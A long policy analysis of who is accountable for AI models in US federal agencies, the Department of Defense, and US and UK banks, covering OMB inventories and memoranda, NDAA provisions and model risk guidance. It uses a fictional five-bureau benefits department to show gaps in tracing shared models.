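The largest gap for an ordinary office is commercial software. OMB considers it "impracticable" to ask for a separate entry each time someone uses an off-the-shelf product, so it lets agencies certify 20 common kinds of use in bulk, including booking travel, sorting incoming email, writing code, drafting documents and summarising long reports. The public can see that an agency uses AI for these tasks, and some agencies publish slightly more. The Department of Energy's *DOE AI Use Case Inventory*, for example, comes with a second spreadsheet that gives an estimated number of licences for each category.

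Bulk reporting is sensible for travel bookings but riskier for chat assistants, because "summarising a long report" could refer to a newsletter or the medical evidence in someone's appeal. Agencies must still list any high-impact use individually, but they can do so only if somebody notices that an employee has started using the assistant for decisions about people. OMB's deputy director for management said that in 2025 more than three-quarters of the largest agencies reported deploying a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees.

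Agencies need not list most basic and applied research, or AI that forms part of a national security system. They can also report a use to OMB but withhold it from the public if the law allows, though OMB forbids them to do this merely to avoid embarrassment. According to EconoTimes, the DHS inspector general found 66 use cases on the department's internal inventory that the department had left off its public one without formal justification.

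Inventories also lose entries over time. An agency must list a retired use case in the next year's inventory but may drop it after that. Even an agency that keeps IDs for its use cases may delete the ID column from the inventory it publishes.

The intelligence community and the Department of Defense are entirely exempt from filing AI inventories with OMB, but the Department of Defense keeps its own lists. For GAO's audit of AI acquisitions, officials let the auditors review a classified list of over 200 AI-related activities, from which GAO chose four to study. In October 2026, GAO reported that, according to CDAO officials, the department had counted 378 AI use cases as of February. The higher number doesn't necessarily mean that AI use nearly doubled, because an "activity" and a "use case" may be different things.

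The later count is only slightly higher than the VA's 367. A list of that length could hardly include the agents that Department of Defense staff built that spring, unless it grouped many of them under single entries.

### Where is this model in use?

Suppose the provider of the foundation model that all five bureaus use announces that one version sometimes drops the word "not" when summarising documents. The department head wants to know by the end of the day which offices use that version. Someone searches the department's inventory for the provider's name.

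| Bureau | What the inventory probably contains | Would the search find it? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Letter sorting, with the mailroom contractor as vendor | Only if A also named the provider |
| B | Fraud detection, developed in-house | No |
| C | Case management, with the software company as vendor | No |
| D | "Summarising reports" and similar lines in the bulk list | No |
| E | Nothing, because the employee who built the agent never reported it | No |

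The search would fail even if Bureaus A to D had all followed OMB's instructions. A list of purposes can be searched for a model only if each entry names the models used. Each entry would also need to give the version, because Bureau B might still be running the faulty version long after Bureau A had replaced it.

ICE's entry for the Mobile Fortify app has the same limitation. ICE officers use the app, which sends images of faces and fingerprints to matching systems at another agency, Customs and Border Protection. EconoTimes reports that ICE lists the app as a deployed, high-impact use and states that it does not own, train, test or evaluate the models. A reader therefore learns what ICE does with the app but has to ask Customs and Border Protection about the matching models.

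GovExec searched the inventories for product names and found 102 use cases that ran on a version of Microsoft's Copilot and 25 mentions of Anthropic's Claude, mostly at the Department of State and the Department of Health and Human Services. When the Trump administration ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's software in 2026, those mentions were a reasonable place to start looking for it. But 25 is a minimum, because the search would miss any contractor's product that used Claude if the inventory entry didn't name it. According to Brookings, most of the 2025 entries give no details of how the agency obtained or built the AI. A product name such as Copilot also doesn't identify the version of the model that the product runs on.

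Federal offices share components. The CIO Council's *AI in Action*, an overview of the inventory under the previous rules, reported that over 35% of the AI in operation ran on an agency's existing data platforms or reused code or data from another use case. OMB's 2025 form has no question about reuse, so agencies can no longer use their inventory entries to trace even the sharing they know about.

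Other records come closer to answering the question. Banks keep inventories of the models themselves, and a bill of materials can list the components inside a product an agency buys.

### The case for the inventory as it is

A public list of model versions would tell most citizens very little. They are more likely to care what an agency does with AI, which the present inventory often records well. The public learned from it, for instance, that the Administration for Children and Families uses AI to find grants and job descriptions that conflict with the president's orders on diversity programmes. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning*, complain about the lack of transparency, but they could object to particular plans because OMB had published them. GAO's auditors also used the inventories to select civilian AI acquisitions, although they had to check with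 officials which entries involved a contract, and agency leaders told them about one recent use missing from the public list.

Risk should also be judged by purpose, because the same model can sort letters in Bureau A and stop an honest claimant's payments in Bureau B. An inventory with one row for the model would hide that difference, as the IRS's single entry for its audit-selection model did.

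More detail would also take more work. Agencies already leave many fields blank, the IRS suspended its quality reviews after losing staff, and the SBA needed more than five years to publish anything. A version number entered in December could be wrong by March if a vendor updated its software. Publishing exact versions might also help attackers match an agency's systems to known weaknesses.

These are good arguments against a longer public form, but they are weaker against a better private record. An agency could record the provider, model, version and accountable official for each use case without publishing any of them. It could start with its high-impact uses, which number only 445 across all reporting agencies. Filling in the extra columns once would not take much work, but keeping them correct would be harder, especially for software like Bureau C's, where only the vendor may know which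 model is inside.

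## Who is formally responsible for a model in the US government?

OMB requires somebody to sign for the riskiest uses of AI, although the public inventory has no column for an accountable official. The rules are in M-25-21, the memorandum behind the inventories, and M-25-22, a companion on buying AI that OMB issued the same day. Neither covers AI in national security systems, so much of the military's AI falls under separate arrangements.

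### Who does what in a civilian agency

M-25-21 (text in AGORA, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, 2025) and M-25-22 (OMB, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, 2025) divide the work as follows.

| Who | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Agency head | Appoints the chief AI officer and enables officials at "the lowest appropriate level" to accept risk |
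| Chief AI officer | Promotes AI, maintains the inventory, sets the process for deciding which uses are high-impact, tracks those uses and grants waivers |
| Governance board (large agencies only) | Coordinates AI policy between offices, with the deputy secretary in the chair and the chief AI officer as vice-chair |
| Programme office | Runs the work that the AI supports, but has no separate list of duties |
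| Authorising official | Authorises the information system before anyone deploys it |
| Vendor | Does what the contract requires |

Before an agency deploys a high-impact use, it must complete an impact assessment, and the person who accepts the risk must sign it. This signature is the closest the federal rules come to naming a model owner. The signer will often work in the programme office, but OMB doesn't specify which office the signer should come from or what happens when the signer leaves. A use case could therefore keep a valid-looking signature from someone who left two years ago.

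The signer may not be the authorising official, who accepts the security and privacy risks of the whole information system. In a fact sheet from the same day, *Eliminating Barriers for Federal Artificial Intelligence Use and Procurement*, the White House promised that accountability for AI would mirror the existing process for government IT and add no new layers of approval. Reusing that process saves time, but an official who can judge whether a system is secure may not know whether its fraud flags are fair.

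The White House wanted chief AI officers to be "change agents and AI advocates", but they must also oversee compliance and decide who gets a waiver. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026), an analysis for the Federation of American Scientists, reports that some have dedicated staff, while others are acting officers or combine the job with unrelated work. Under the Biden administration's rules, the chief AI officer or an advisory board had to carry out the independent review of a risky use. Now anyone in the agency who didn't help develop the AI can do it. This takes the review away from the agency's chief promoter of AI, but could give it to someone too junior to object.

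### What a high-impact use requires

OMB presumes that some uses are high-impact, including diagnosing patients, detecting fraud against government services and deciding whether someone remains eligible for a benefit. An official who thinks a use on this list doesn't qualify must explain why in writing to the chief AI officer, who can overrule the official. A use can be high-impact even if a person makes the final decision.

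For every high-impact use, OMB directs agencies to follow minimum practices, of which there are seven:

1. Test the AI before deployment. An agency without access to the model can query it and check the answers, or give the vendor test data.
2. Complete the impact assessment, including the independent review and the signature.
3. Monitor the AI for harm and for changes in the system, its data or the way people use it.
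4. Train the people who operate it.
5. Provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe.
6. Give people affected by a decision a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate.
7. Let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate.

An agency must safely stop using any high-impact AI that doesn't meet these requirements. The agency and its chief AI officer are responsible for this, but the person who can switch the tool off may be a system owner or a vendor.

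Only the chief AI officer can waive a requirement, and she can't delegate the decision. She must find in writing that meeting the requirement would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. She must also report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, certify each year that it is still valid, and publish a summary. Small, short pilots are exempt if she certifies them and the agency follows the practices where it can.

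The rules also cover repurposing. OMB counts a change in an AI's purpose or context as a "significant modification" if the change makes earlier evaluations misleading. In each impact assessment, the agency must explain how it will reassess the AI after such a modification.

### What agencies did by the deadline

For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to meet the 3 April 2026 deadline. By then, the Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the safeguard fields for all 90 of its deployed high-impact uses, and had retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short. The threat of having to stop such uses seems to have had some effect.

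Other replies were less convincing. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed unfinished monitoring protocols and no completed independent review. The Department of State gave no information about appeals for either of its two remaining high-impact uses. The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services had neither replied nor published updated inventories, so the public couldn't check whether they had followed the rules.

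The Department of Energy reclassified two uses of Microsoft's Copilot at Oak Ridge National Laboratory as not high-impact, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records management system. Both decisions may well be right, because an office assistant is rarely the principal basis for a decision about someone's rights. But officials who want less paperwork have a reason to reclassify a use rather than seek a waiver, because reclassifying removes all seven requirements, while a waiver lifts only the ones it names and has to be justified again every year.

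This may help explain why FedScoop found so few waivers. One of the few was at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the Department of Energy had waived independent review for a document-search tool. The department classed that tool as not high-impact, so it shouldn't have needed a waiver. Agencies also handle waiver requests differently. Langevin reports that the General Services Administration sends them to its chief AI officer and a senior board, whereas the small agency that supervises offenders in Washington, D.C. was still writing its procedure.

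### What the vendor owes

OMB's memo M-25-22 binds vendors only through the terms it tells agencies to put in their contracts. A contract for AI must let the agency evaluate the system regularly and require the vendor to provide the access and time to do so. The agency should run its independent tests on data that the vendor can't see. FEMA lacked this kind of power over its hazard-planning tool. The memo applies to contracts from solicitations issued since about the end of September 2025, and to older contracts when an agency extends them.

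OMB is much less firm about changes to a model. It encourages agencies to require vendors to meet performance standards before deploying a new version and to roll back any version that fails. Agencies need only consider requiring notice before a vendor adds new AI features. An agency could therefore comply with M-25-22 and still learn that a model had changed only when its staff noticed.

The memorandum does not cover AI that a contractor chooses to use incidentally, but agencies must decide whether a contract should require disclosure of such use. It also does not cover common commercial products with some AI inside, such as a word processor that suggests text.

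In December 2025, OMB added a third memorandum, M-26-04, to the buying rules. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) is meant to keep "woke AI" out of government, but it also requires an agency buying a large language model to ask for the model's acceptable use policy and a card describing the model, system or data. The agency must also request information about a language model inside other software. OMB acknowledges that a reseller may know little about the model it sells, and that what the agency can learn depends on whether the developer cooperates. Agencies can also ask the reseller what filters, instructions or fine-tuning it added, but they don't have to. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

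### The five bureaus under these rules

The fictional benefits department has to follow all three memoranda. Its bureaus' duties differ because the rules apply to uses, contracts and information systems.

| Bureau | Is the use high-impact? | Who holds the duty? | Where is the overlap or gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, letter sorting | Probably not | A's head and the system's authorising official | Nobody has to assess its effect on claimants |
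| B, fraud flags | Presumed so | Whoever signs B's impact assessment | B must monitor a model that A can change |
| C, case management | If staff base decisions mainly on its summaries | C, plus the vendor under its contract | The contract may not require notice of a new model |
| D, chat service | For some tasks, such as appeals | The office running the service and the office deciding appeals | Each may think that the other has checked |
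| E, automated agent | Probably, because it closes cases | The department and its chief AI officer | Nobody has signed for it |

OMB's memo M-25-21 tells agencies to reuse models and share those they have had built, so Bureau B followed it by reusing A's model. But the memo doesn't specify who must maintain a shared model or warn its other users about a change. B can't rely on A's paperwork, because catching fraud is a new purpose that needs its own tests, assessment and signature. B must then monitor the fraud tool closely, but A, which controls the underlying model, has no such duty because sorting letters isn't high-impact.

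In Bureau D, the authorising official approved a general chat service and probably never considered appeals. When a caseworker bases a refusal mainly on the assistant's summary, that use becomes high-impact, whether or not anyone has classified it. OMB says agencies should have a policy on acceptable uses of generative AI. This department's policy could forbid using the assistant for appeals or name the office that must approve it. If the policy doesn't mention appeals, the chat service's managers and the appeals office can each reasonably say the other is responsible.

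Bureau E's agent breaks the rules because nobody tested it, assessed it or accepted its risk. The department must stop using it, but the chief AI officer can't enforce that because she doesn't know the agent exists. These rules also don't give the shared foundation model an owner. The chief AI officer tracks high-impact uses and the governance board coordinates the bureaus, but neither is required to find every office affected when the provider changes the model.

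### The Department of Defense moves its AI office

The Department of Defense has changed both the office that leads its AI work and the official that office reports to. In 2018 it created the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center to speed up the delivery of AI. In 2022 it merged the center into the CDAO, which reported directly to the deputy secretary. In August 2025 it moved the CDAO under the under secretary for research and engineering, who is also the department's chief technology officer. The military services and combatant commands also have their own technology and AI leaders.

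In March 2022 GAO found that the department had issued no guidance clearly defining each component's responsibilities for AI. GAO had reviewed the department's plans, interviewed officials and surveyed the whole department. The department agreed with all of GAO's seven recommendations, and GAO has since closed six, including those on strategy, common terminology and a plan for an inventory. The seventh, to define roles, was still open in August 2026.

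In September 2024 department officials expected to publish a charter for the CDAO by October, followed by a directive on the components' roles. The charter was published in November 2024, but the directive had not been published by August 2025, when the charter also needed updating because of the reorganisation. A year later officials were still coordinating both documents and estimated that they would finish by April 2027, five years after GAO's recommendation.

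The department argues that the move has helped. In Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), Andrew Mapes, the CDAO's acting principal deputy, said that it had let the office concentrate on delivering AI and spared it from running its own business office. He also thought the move had made AI more prominent, though some analysts had warned that it would push AI further down the hierarchy. Emil Michael, the under secretary, had justified the wider consolidation by citing overlapping responsibilities and unclear authority.

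Michael's complaint is close to GAO's, so the auditors and the department may agree on more than it seems. GAO hasn't objected to consolidation, but it is concerned that components may not agree on who is responsible for what and who makes decisions until the department writes it down. Mapes could be right that the CDAO now launches tools faster, although he gave no delivery times. Even so, an Army unit that adapts one of those tools could still be unsure who has to retest it. The reorganisation also gave officials another document to rewrite, but it doesn't fully explain the delay, because the directive was already late.

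Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has pressed for speed, arguing in his AI strategy of January 2026 that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted in Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026). Congress has added to the pressure with a requirement for mandatory timelines on authorising officials' work on cloud-hosted services, listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

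### Section 1533 and its deadlines

Congress also ordered the department to assess its models. Section 1533 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires a cross-functional team under the head of the CDAO, with members from the services, the combatant commands and other offices. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) gives these deadlines:

| Deadline | What the department must do |
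|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | Set up the team |
| 1 January 2027 | Designate "functional leads" for AI applications |
| 1 June 2027 | Finish a standard assessment framework and governance structure |
| 1 January 2028 | Finish assessing all major AI systems |
| 30 June 2030 | Name a successor to the team, which ends that December |

The framework must cover performance standards, documentation, testing, security and compliance with the department's ethical principles. Functional leads are organisations that have expertise in a particular area and can set assessment standards for it. The CDAO will be the functional lead for business systems and will give department-wide guidance on commercial models.

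It isn't publicly clear whether the department met the only 2026 deadline. The law requires a briefing to Congress's defence committees within 30 days of each milestone, but it doesn't require a public announcement. Basumallik and colleagues found the same lack of public information about a separate committee on advanced AI, which was due by 1 April 2026. At the end of June, no public material showed whether that committee existed.

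The deadlines are in an awkward order: if the department keeps to its estimate, it will designate the functional leads about three months before it finishes defining its components' roles. The framework will arrive more than a year after the department began removing Anthropic's models. In June 2026 President Trump also gave the department and the intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing procedures so they could adopt the most advanced models quickly. Basumallik and colleagues could not tell how those revisions would fit with the team's guidelines for future models.

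The required assessments also leave out many systems because they cover only "major" ones. A major system must have at least 500 users in the department each year, support military operations or the department's other functions, and be part of, or materially affect, an important information system. Basumallik and colleagues object that some of the most powerful systems may have only a few users. A targeting tool for forty analysts would not require an assessment. Nor would most of the agents that employees built in spring 2026, unless the department counted them as parts of one platform.

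Section 1533 is clearer about who assesses models than about who answers for them. For example, a functional lead could set a good test for logistics software, but the department could still have nobody responsible for explaining why a base kept using software that failed that test.

### Proposals for fiscal 2027

Two proposals for the next defence authorisation act deal with what happens after a model goes into use. Both appear in the May 2026 subcommittee text of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026) reported that the full committee approved its bill on 4 June. Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) reported that by mid-October the House had passed a version, while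 the Senate's version was still its armed services committee's bill. The two chambers still had to agree on a text, so the details could change.

The first proposal would make one official responsible for receiving reports of AI incidents across the department, including near misses and cases where a system acted outside its approved limits. If an incident needed a department-wide response, the official would have to require a corrective plan and confirm that any fixes were in place before use of the system continued. Staff and contractors who reported problems in good faith would be protected from retaliation. Reports of failures could then reach someone with the power to act on them, even if nobody knew who owned the model.

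The second would have the CDAO aim to make new AI systems available on the department's shared platforms within 30 days of their public release. The CDAO would also have to keep a registry of each system's version history, performance and security status, information that the civilian inventories lack. But the registry would cover only centrally managed platforms that serve several parts of the department, so it wouldn't include a model inside a single programme's software.

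## How do banks and other companies assign responsibility for models?

US bank regulators asked banks to assign owners to their models in 2011, fourteen years before OMB issued M-25-21. Ownership is part of model risk management, in which banks list, test, approve and monitor the models they use to make lending decisions, value investments or calculate how much capital to hold. In April 2026 the regulators replaced the 2011 guidance with a shorter text that does not mention model owners.

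### What regulators asked for in 2011

The Federal Reserve published *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Bankers usually call it SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's covering letter. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted the text in 2017, with technical changes, as its *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*.

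The regulators were worried that a model may contain errors, and that people may use a sound model for a job it doesn't suit. A bank can do the latter deliberately, by applying an old model to a new product, or by accident, when customers start behaving differently and the model stays the same.

Under the FDIC version, a model's owner is ultimately accountable for how the bank uses the model and how well it performs, subject to the bank's own policies. The owner must make sure that the model is properly developed, implemented and used, and that it has been validated and approved. The owner must also promptly identify new or changed models and give the people checking them the information they need. Business units are generally responsible for the risk from models that support their own strategies. The head of car lending would therefore normally own the car-loan model, even if statisticians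 elsewhere in the bank had built it.

Control staff who are separate from a model's owner manage its validation and should have the authority to restrict its use. They can let a business use a model before validation is complete, but only temporarily and under conditions such as a deadline. Internal auditors check that both owners and control staff follow the bank's policies, and the board of directors is ultimately responsible for the whole arrangement. Outside examiners can also question the bank.

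The regulators called useful criticism "effective challenge", meaning that informed, objective people find a model's limitations and get the model changed. Such people need an incentive to object, the technical skill to do it well and enough standing that the model's owner can't ignore them. One sign of that standing is a record of cases in which validators' findings led the bank to change a model or the way it used one. The regulators didn't think complaints from users were enough, because users are less likely to object to a result that helps them. A sales team that earns a bonus on every loan might never mention that the model approves loans too easily.

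Validation is the formal version of this challenge. The validators didn't build the model, don't use it and have no stake in the verdict. They examine its design, monitor it in operation and compare its predictions with what happened. If a model predicted that 3% of borrowers would default, they would check how many did, using a period that the developers hadn't used to build the model. The bank should review every model at least once a year and validate material changes before putting them into use. It can't leave the validation of a vendor's model to the vendor. If the vendor won't show its code, the bank can vary the inputs to see how the output changes, or compare the results with another model's. It should also have a plan in case it loses the vendor.

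The inventory in the 2011 guidance is much closer than OMB's to the record a department would need to trace a faulty model. One party keeps a list for the whole bank of models in use, in development and recently retired. Each entry should describe a model's purpose, actual use and any restrictions, and name the people responsible for developing and validating it. The regulators also thought it useful to list a model's components, including any other models inside it. If the fictional benefits department kept such a list, its head could search for the shared foundation model by name, provided Bureau C's vendor had disclosed it. She still might not learn which offices had the faulty version, because the guidance suggests recording when a model was last updated but doesn't mention version numbers.

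Monitoring should confirm that any use beyond a model's original scope is valid. A variation that needs its own validation should have its own inventory entry, with a cross-reference to the original. Bureau B's fraud tool would then have had a separate entry that referred to the letter sorter it came from. When Bureau A changed the sorter, the sorter's owner would have had to report the change, and the keeper of the inventory could have seen that Bureau B needed a warning. The IRS's single entry for three uses of its audit-selection model would have been hard to defend if the model needed separate validation for each group of taxpayers.

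The 2011 guidance is less useful for Bureaus D and E. It has no rule for choosing an owner when many units share a model, as they do with a department-wide chat service. It also relies on somebody reporting a new model, and the employee who built Bureau E's agent never reported it.

### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the three regulators replaced the 2011 guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2.

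| Subject | 2011 guidance (SR 11-7) | 2026 guidance (SR 26-2) |
|---|---|---|
| Model owner | Has "ultimate accountability" for use and performance | Term absent; banks identify who is responsible for key activities |
| Board and senior managers | Board ultimately responsible; senior managers run the framework | No mention of either |
| Definition of a model | A quantitative method that produces quantitative estimates | Only "complex" methods; leaves out simple spreadsheet arithmetic and rule-based software without statistical, economic or financial theory behind it |
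| Inventory | One list for the whole bank, including recently retired models and the names of responsible people | "Common industry practice"; enough information to understand the risks |
| Validation | By people with no stake in the result; review at least once a year | Rigour matters more than organisational structure; no fixed interval |
| New use of a model | Confirm that the extension is valid | Consider more analysis and review existing controls |
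| Aggregate risk | Assess models together as well as singly | The same |
| Vendor models | Validate the bank's own use; plan for losing the vendor | Validate and monitor; no mention of losing the vendor |
| Generative and agentic AI | No mention | Out of scope |
| Size of bank | No threshold in the Federal Reserve's text; generally $1 billion in assets in the FDIC's | Mainly above $30 billion |
| If a bank doesn't follow it | Tells banks what they "should" do | No supervisory criticism for that alone |

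The 2011 guidance repeatedly uses the phrase "model owner", which the newer guidance doesn't use at all. The Federal Reserve still recommends "well-defined accountability" and says a bank should identify the individuals responsible for development, validation and monitoring. But dividing up these activities doesn't settle who answers for the result. Suppose a bank's car-loan model approves far too many people who then default, even though the developer followed the design, the validator ran the agreed tests and the monitoring team sent its reports on time. Under the 2011 guidance, the model owner would still have had to explain the losses. A bank could now follow the new guidance fully and have nobody who must explain them, because each person answers only for their own part, which is an example of Thompson's problem of many hands.

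The large banks may well keep their model owners. They have had fifteen years to build policies and committees around the role, and the new guidance doesn't discourage it. The change matters more for banks that are setting up their systems now or want to save money.

The new guidance also defines model risk more narrowly, as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences. The 2011 text covered adverse consequences generally, including damage to a bank's reputation. A model that wrongly blocks a few hundred customers' accounts could cause them serious trouble while costing the bank very little.

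The guidance contains no enforceable standards. An examiner who finds a model with no owner can't criticise the bank for departing from the guidance. Regulators can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. The guidance mostly doesn't apply to smaller banks, unless they use many complex models or do business well beyond ordinary community banking.

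Some important parts of the 2011 approach remain. Banks should still consider aggregate risk, including the danger that several models rely on the same data or assumptions and go wrong together. Models should still face effective challenge from people independent enough to be objective. *Revised Guide on Model Risk Management*, by the consultancy Management Solutions, interprets the new text as putting more weight on the quality of a review than on where the reviewer sits in the organisation. That makes some sense, since a validator in a separate department can still be too timid to fail a model. But judging the quality of a review takes an examiner much longer than checking an organisation chart.

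### Why regulators left out generative AI

According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the regulators drew on their supervisory experience, feedback from the industry and advances in modelling. They wanted each bank to match its effort to its own risks. The OCC had told community banks in 2025 that they didn't have to validate their models every year. There is a reasonable case for this, because a small bank can spend a lot validating a model that could do it little harm.

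The guidance doesn't cover generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, or agentic AI, which takes actions, because the regulators consider these models "novel and rapidly evolving". The regulators say banks should use their own risk management to decide what controls such tools need.

Critics thought the guidance left out the AI that banks most needed help with. An article in American Banker, *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, complained that bankers would have to resolve many concerns themselves, especially about agents. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, accepted that the technology may be moving too fast for definitive guidance, but argued that banks still had to address the risks. A post on FINOS's *Community Blog* (2026) instead described the gap as an opportunity for the industry,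 because the regulators had also promised to ask for public comments on banks' use of AI.

The exclusion probably changed less than it seems to. The 2011 definition required a quantitative output, so an assistant that summarised loan applications in prose arguably never counted as a model. For methods like that, the FDIC text has only a footnote recommending rigorous controls. The exclusion has a clearer effect when a bank uses a language model to produce a number, such as an applicant's probability of default. The old definition would have covered that use, but SR 26-2 excludes it because of the kind of model involved. OMB takes the opposite approach and bases safeguards on how serious the decision is.

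In April the OCC said that the request for public comments would come "in the near future", but there was no public sign of it by early December 2026. Meanwhile, examiners had begun to ask banks about AI during routine examinations, according to a Reuters report summarised in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argued that examiners could use some of their existing tools to make sure AI systems operate safely.

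Other officials wanted more oversight. The umbrella group for state regulators, whose members supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions and risk tiers for examiners to use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). A week later, Pape (2026) reported in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that a group of attorneys general wanted Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal regulators on agentic AI. In October the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, warning that they could obstruct the oversight needed to keep ahead of growing risks from AI (Law360, *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*). These policies could also matter for a bank where nobody owns an important model, since early criticism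 from an examiner is one of the easier ways to get an owner assigned.

### The owner returns, as an option

On 4 November 2026 the OCC, acting alone, filled part of the gap with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework to help its examiners evaluate banks' use of generative and agentic AI. "Super intelligence" is the OCC's new term, taken from a recent executive order, for what it previously called artificial intelligence. The OCC used AI to help prepare the framework and had a human review, edit and approve it.

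Under this framework, a bank can classify AI by what would happen if it failed and how much freedom it has to act, rather than by how sophisticated it is. For example, the OCC says a simple rule-based agent that can initiate payments could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write internal drafts. SR 26-2 would not cover either system.

This document again includes owners, though in a different form. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank's board and senior managers may identify accountable executives and "use-case owners". The inventory may link each system's permitted uses to its ownership and origin, and internal reports may list the accountable owners of important uses.

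A use-case owner suits a shared foundation model better than a model owner does. In the benefits department, one person could answer for routing letters and another for fraud flags, though both uses depend on the same model. Somebody would still have to tell them when the model changed. The word "may" is important because, according to Morrison Foerster, the framework creates no new expectations or requirements for banks. The framework is also written for the OCC's own examiners, so a bank under another federal regulator may never hear about use-case owners from its examiner.

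### The United Kingdom names a senior manager

British banks face broader expectations and more personal accountability. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, set out its principles for model risk management in supervisory statement SS1/23. The statement took effect in May 2024 and applies to banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate regulatory capital, according to the software vendor Glacis. Many smaller banks don't have that permission.

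SS1/23 treats a model as a quantitative method that turns input data into output, according to the consultancy Broadstone (2024). Banks should also apply parts of the framework to significant rule-based methods, which the US regulators now leave out. Banks need a comprehensive inventory of their models, which they sort into tiers so that the riskiest get the most attention. The PRA made the principles neutral about technology but deliberately covered factors relevant to AI models, according to the law firm TLT in *Bank of England and PRA set out plans for safe AI innovation*. It didn't write separate rules for AI.

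Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, a bank must give each senior manager a written statement of their responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can take action against her personally if they show that she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat customers, relies on this regime and other existing rules rather than new ones for AI. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that the FCA has indicated it will publish guidance, which may cover AI, at the end of 2026.

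This regime comes close to accountability in Bovens's sense, since there is a named actor, a forum that can question her, and a real possibility of a penalty. Its weakness is that the senior manager is far removed from any particular model. A chief risk officer may be responsible for hundreds of models and could reasonably argue that she could not have known about a defect in one of them. The regime works better if model owners below her can explain what happened.

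There is little data on how firms divide this responsibility. According to Glacis, the FCA found that 84% of surveyed firms had an individual accountable for their approach to AI, and that most firms reported three or more accountable people or bodies. One executive may be responsible for the overall approach while others answer for particular uses, but it could also be that each expects another to deal with a problem. The Bank of England and the FCA survey firms about AI every two years, but no results from a 2026 survey appeared to be public by early December.

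### What the PRA found in banks' inventories

The PRA's own review of how banks govern AI models provides better evidence. The PRA presented the findings to 21 firms on 20 and 22 October 2025, according to the Bank of England's *The PRA holds model risk management roundtable on artificial intelligence* (2025).

The Bank of England's *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025) describes inventories that contradicted firms' own policies. In the PRA's example, a firm's policy might rate every AI model as at least medium complexity, while its inventory lists AI models as low. The PRA didn't publish how many of the 21 firms had made this mistake. It can happen even when a model has a named owner, if nobody compares the inventory with the policy. Firms often told the PRA that a model's tier determines how frequently they monitor it, so a model in too low a tier may get fewer checks than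 its owner thinks.

The PRA also questioned some of the tools that validators use to explain AI models. These tools estimate how much each input, such as income or age, contributed to a prediction. They assume that the inputs are independent, which is seldom true of real data, so they can rank the inputs in the wrong order. A validator might then wrongly tell a model's owner that the model relies mainly on income.

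The consultancy Oliver Wyman (2025) heard about similar problems in the same month, at a discussion with heads of model risk from 10 banks and building societies. Early experiments with AI had exposed gaps in how firms classified, listed, monitored and validated their models. Ten volunteers at a consultancy's event are weak evidence about the whole industry, but they had little reason to exaggerate their own departments' failings.

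Banks seem fairly happy with SS1/23. The Bank of England held three further meetings in late 2025 with banks and insurers, who supported its approach, and most saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI. Regulated firms rarely ask for more regulation, so their support doesn't show that the principles work, and their doubts are more informative. Several participants said that the usual approach to validation, which depends on understanding how a model turns inputs into outputs, couldn't last as generative AI and agents spread. They wanted to put more effort into testing, monitoring and limiting what the whole system does.

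They are probably right about the technology, but the change would limit what an owner can answer for. An owner who relied on tests could show a regulator that a lending system had passed all of them and made few mistakes overall, but might still be unable to tell a customer why it rejected his application.

### Companies outside banking

In most other industries, no supervisor routinely examines a company's model inventory, so there is no equivalent of the PRA's review. A manufacturer or retailer can copy the banks' system, invent its own or do nothing, and outsiders usually find out which only after something has gone wrong.

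The published figures come largely from commercially sponsored surveys. In Anaconda's survey, nearly a fifth of organisations had no formal record of their models' dependencies, so they couldn't have filled in the "components" field that bank regulators recommended in 2011. The survey doesn't show whether the rest had accurate records, and the PRA's findings are a reason to doubt that they did, since even supervised banks had entries that broke their own policies.

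Unsanctioned use, meaning staff using AI that their employer hasn't approved, is harder still to measure. The Cloud Security Alliance's survey could count only the unknown agents that someone had found. A company with good detection tools could report more of them than a company that never looked, so a high figure may indicate better management.

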